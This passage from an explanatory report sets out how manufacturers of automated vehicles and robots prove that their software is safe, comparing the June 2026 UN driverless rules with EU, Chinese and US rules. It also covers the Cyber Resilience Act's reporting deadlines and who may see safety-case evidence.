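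To close a recall properly, a company therefore needs evidence that every affected car has the new software and that the software removes the danger. Version reports or attestations can show that the software is installed. Waymo can update close to 100 per cent of its cars because it owns them, whereas a carmaker has to wait for customers to update theirs. Showing that the software removes the danger takes repeated tests and measurements on the road.

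The formula for clean audit samples gives a rough estimate of the driving needed. If the old software had wrongly passed one stopped school bus in 500, the updated cars would need about 1,500 encounters without a violation to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the rate had fallen. A fleet might need weeks to collect that many, and the company could keep its cars away from school routes in the meantime. Tracking violations per encounter would reveal an incomplete fix sooner than counting updated cars.

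### The UN rules of June 2026

Regulators are starting to require safety cases by law. On 24 June 2026, UNECE's World Forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two closely related texts: UN Regulation 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and Global Technical Regulation 26, which falls under a separate 1998 treaty whose members include the United States.

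Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an expected start date about a month after adoption, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July and gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect around the end of January 2027. The technical regulation has no direct effect on national law. Each signatory is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of it, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026). In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley Austin says the US "almost certainly" won't copy the text into its own regulations.

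Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, meaning processes for managing safety from the first design to the last vehicle in use. They will also have to submit a safety case, prove that their simulations are credible, monitor the vehicles on the road and report to the authorities. Each vehicle will have to record safety-relevant data. Sidley adds that the January draft required periodic internal and external audits, and required manufacturers to update their list of hazards using what they learned from incidents.

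The rules contain few numbers. The January draft, for example, stated that the driving behaviour of the automated driving system (ADS) "shall not cause a collision". Japan's representative told the World Forum that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). The system has to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Draft guidance leaves it to manufacturers to explain how they apply that standard and does not presume that any one method is better, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

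This flexibility is reasonable, because developers could tune a system to a fixed test course and no course covers every street. But it makes two companies' evidence hard to compare, and a manufacturer can pick the comparison that suits it. Much will depend on the skill of each authority's assessors. A guidance document dated 13 November, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, is meant to help authorities apply the rules consistently.

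### Software changes and suppliers under the UN rules

A new software version still has to go through the update processes of Regulation 156. It is less clear how large a change must be before an authority has to review the safety case again. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in May 2026, a month before the rules were adopted, the drafting group listed "system updates and thresholds" among its topics for later work.

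In October the Netherlands proposed certifying how companies manage AI, including how they collect data, test models and control changes. One aim, according to GlobalAutoRegs, is to avoid reapproving a vehicle each time its AI model is updated. This would speed up useful corrections, but authorities would depend even more on hashes and test results for each version.

Japan raised a related problem with some newer driving systems, which use one AI model for everything from interpreting camera images to choosing a path. Japan's paper lists concerns about limited insight into the model's decisions, poor reproducibility and difficulty in finding the cause of an accident. Requirements are also harder to trace. Engineers can link a requirement to detect pedestrians at 40 metres to a detector program in a conventional system, but a single model has no separate part to link it to. Every retraining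 therefore puts every related test result in doubt.

The main open question for suppliers is who has to prove what. The UK and its approval agency, the VCA, have suggested that an authority could approve a driving system separately from any vehicle. A firm that sells the same system to three carmakers would then go through one assessment instead of three, and an independent auditor would examine the supplier's processes directly.

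Their paper also lists difficulties, including dividing the requirements, unclear legal responsibility and suppliers that withhold information. Withheld information could considerably weaken a carmaker's safety case. A carmaker that receives only an approval certificate can't check whether the supplier's tests used the same sensors, mounted at the same height, as its own cars. The paper suggests shared safety management requirements and validation in the actual vehicle, which would reduce that risk. A carmaker could also contractually require suppliers to provide the hashes and test results for every release.

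### How the EU's rules compare

The EU's own rules for driverless vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), also require a safety management system, evidence that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk, and reports on its performance in use. The table compares the UN rules with the original EU text. The Commission has since amended that text, so a manufacturer applying now should check each point against the consolidated version of 24 March 2026.

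| | UN Regulation 185 | EU Regulation 2022/1426, original text |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Cars, vans, buses, lorries and some light four-wheelers | Cars, vans, buses and lorries |
| Uses | Not tied to a particular use | Predefined areas, fixed routes between two points, and automated parking |
| Comparison with people | A competent and careful human driver | A manually driven vehicle in a comparable service and situation |
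| Software identity | An RXSWIN under Regulation 156 where the manufacturer uses one | Its own identifier, the R2022/1426SWIN |

The two comparisons with human drivers can lead to different results. Suppose human-driven taxis in a city have 4 injury crashes per 10 million kilometres, and those with careful drivers have 2. A robotaxi with 3 would meet the EU's definition because it is safer than the average taxi, but it might fail the UN's because it is less safe than a careful driver. The UN standard is stricter here, but the EU's is easier to apply. Cities have crash figures for taxis but don't record which drivers are careful.

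The EU text also separates the data a manufacturer collects (monitoring) from the data it sends to the authority (reporting). An authority that wants to know how often cars ran unapproved software would have to make sure the reported data include this figure.

China has taken a third approach. Its mandatory national standard for automated driving, GB 44721, applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that China's delegate told the UN working group that the national rules build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions.

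### The Cyber Resilience Act's deadlines

Robots and many drones fall outside these vehicle rules, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers their security. Since 11 September 2026, it has required makers of connected products to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the deadlines.

Suppose a maker of warehouse robots learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 5 October that someone is exploiting a flaw in its products:

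| Step | Deadline | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the company becomes aware | Tuesday 6 October, 9 a.m. |
| Full notification | 72 hours after it becomes aware | Thursday 8 October, 9 a.m. |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available | 3 November, if the fix is ready on 20 October |

For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month. The manufacturer reports once, through a single online platform. The report goes to the national computer security team in the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment, and normally to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the same time. The national team forwards it to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is on sale, though in exceptional cases it may delay this for security reasons. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

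The 14 days start on the day a fix is available, even if it has not reached the robots, so a company can meet all three deadlines while most of its fleet is still vulnerable.

The deadlines also do not start when a researcher reports a flaw that nobody has exploited. Even if these rules had applied in 2025, the researchers' messages to Unitree would not by themselves have required the company to notify anyone.

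The act's scope depends on which other EU law applies to a product:

| Product | Covered by the act? |
|---|---|
| Cars, vans, buses and lorries | No, because EU vehicle-safety law already sets cybersecurity rules for them |
| Warehouse, delivery and household robots with a data connection | Generally yes |
| Ordinary consumer drones | Apparently yes |
| Drones certified under EU aviation law | No |
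| Robots and drones made only for defence or national security | No |

The reporting duty also applies to products sold before it began, while most of the act's other requirements, such as those on secure design, start on 11 December 2027. The manufacturer of a small delivery robot can face a 24-hour reporting deadline that doesn't apply to the manufacturer of a robotaxi, which has to report on attacks at least once a year under UN Regulation 155. This difference has more to do with how the EU divides its laws than with danger, since the robotaxi is heavier and faster.

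### Who gets to see the evidence

Most of the evidence in a safety case stays inside the company. The usual position is roughly as follows:

| Evidence | Manufacturer | Supplier | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code and build records | Its own, but often not its suppliers' | Its own | In an audit or investigation | Only for open-source parts |
| Software reports from vehicles | All | Only if the contract provides for it | In an audit or investigation | No |
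| Safety case | All | The parts it wrote | Before approval under the UN and EU rules; in the US, on request | Only what the company chooses to publish |
| Recall reports | All | If its part is at fault | Yes | Yes, in the US |

Suppliers get less information than they need. A firm that writes braking software may never learn that 5 per cent of the cars still run its previous version, so it can't judge how urgent a newly discovered flaw is. The carmaker could share that number without revealing anything about its customers.

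UL 4600 doesn't require a company to show its safety case to outsiders. An assessment report under the standard states how far the company met the requirements, but not what the safety case contains. A reader can therefore learn that an assessor found the safety case complete, but can't check it for missing hazards.

US rules make more information public about failures than about the safety arguments made beforehand. Besides recall reports, NHTSA collects reports of crashes that involve automated driving and publishes much of the data. In 2026 it asked to continue collecting crash reports for three more years, using a shorter form focused more on safety-critical information. Earlier forms had a field for the version of the driving software, which companies could ask NHTSA to keep confidential. Without the version, outsiders can't tell whether an update reduced a company's crashes.

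NHTSA is also preparing new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and data reporting. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the comment period runs until 31 July 2027. A final text is therefore unlikely before then.

The UN rules will give authorities much more data, but how much they may pass on is still unsettled. The European Commission has proposed confidentiality rules for sharing the monitoring data, and the UK has criticised the limited scope of the existing provision. *Shaping the standard* (2026), from the suppliers' association CLEPA, warns that having to keep too much data would raise storage costs and complicate vehicle designs. This is a fair objection to storing hours of video but a weak one for software records, since a hash and a date for each ECU take up only a few kilobytes per car.

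Companies have good reasons to keep some evidence private. Details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers, and source code is valuable to competitors. Neither reason applies to the hash of each release, the share of cars outside the approved baseline, or the dates on which an indicator crossed its threshold. A company could publish these every quarter, along with the thresholds, and hold back the details of a flaw until most of the fleet has the fix. Researchers could then check whether the company restricted its cars when its safety case required it.
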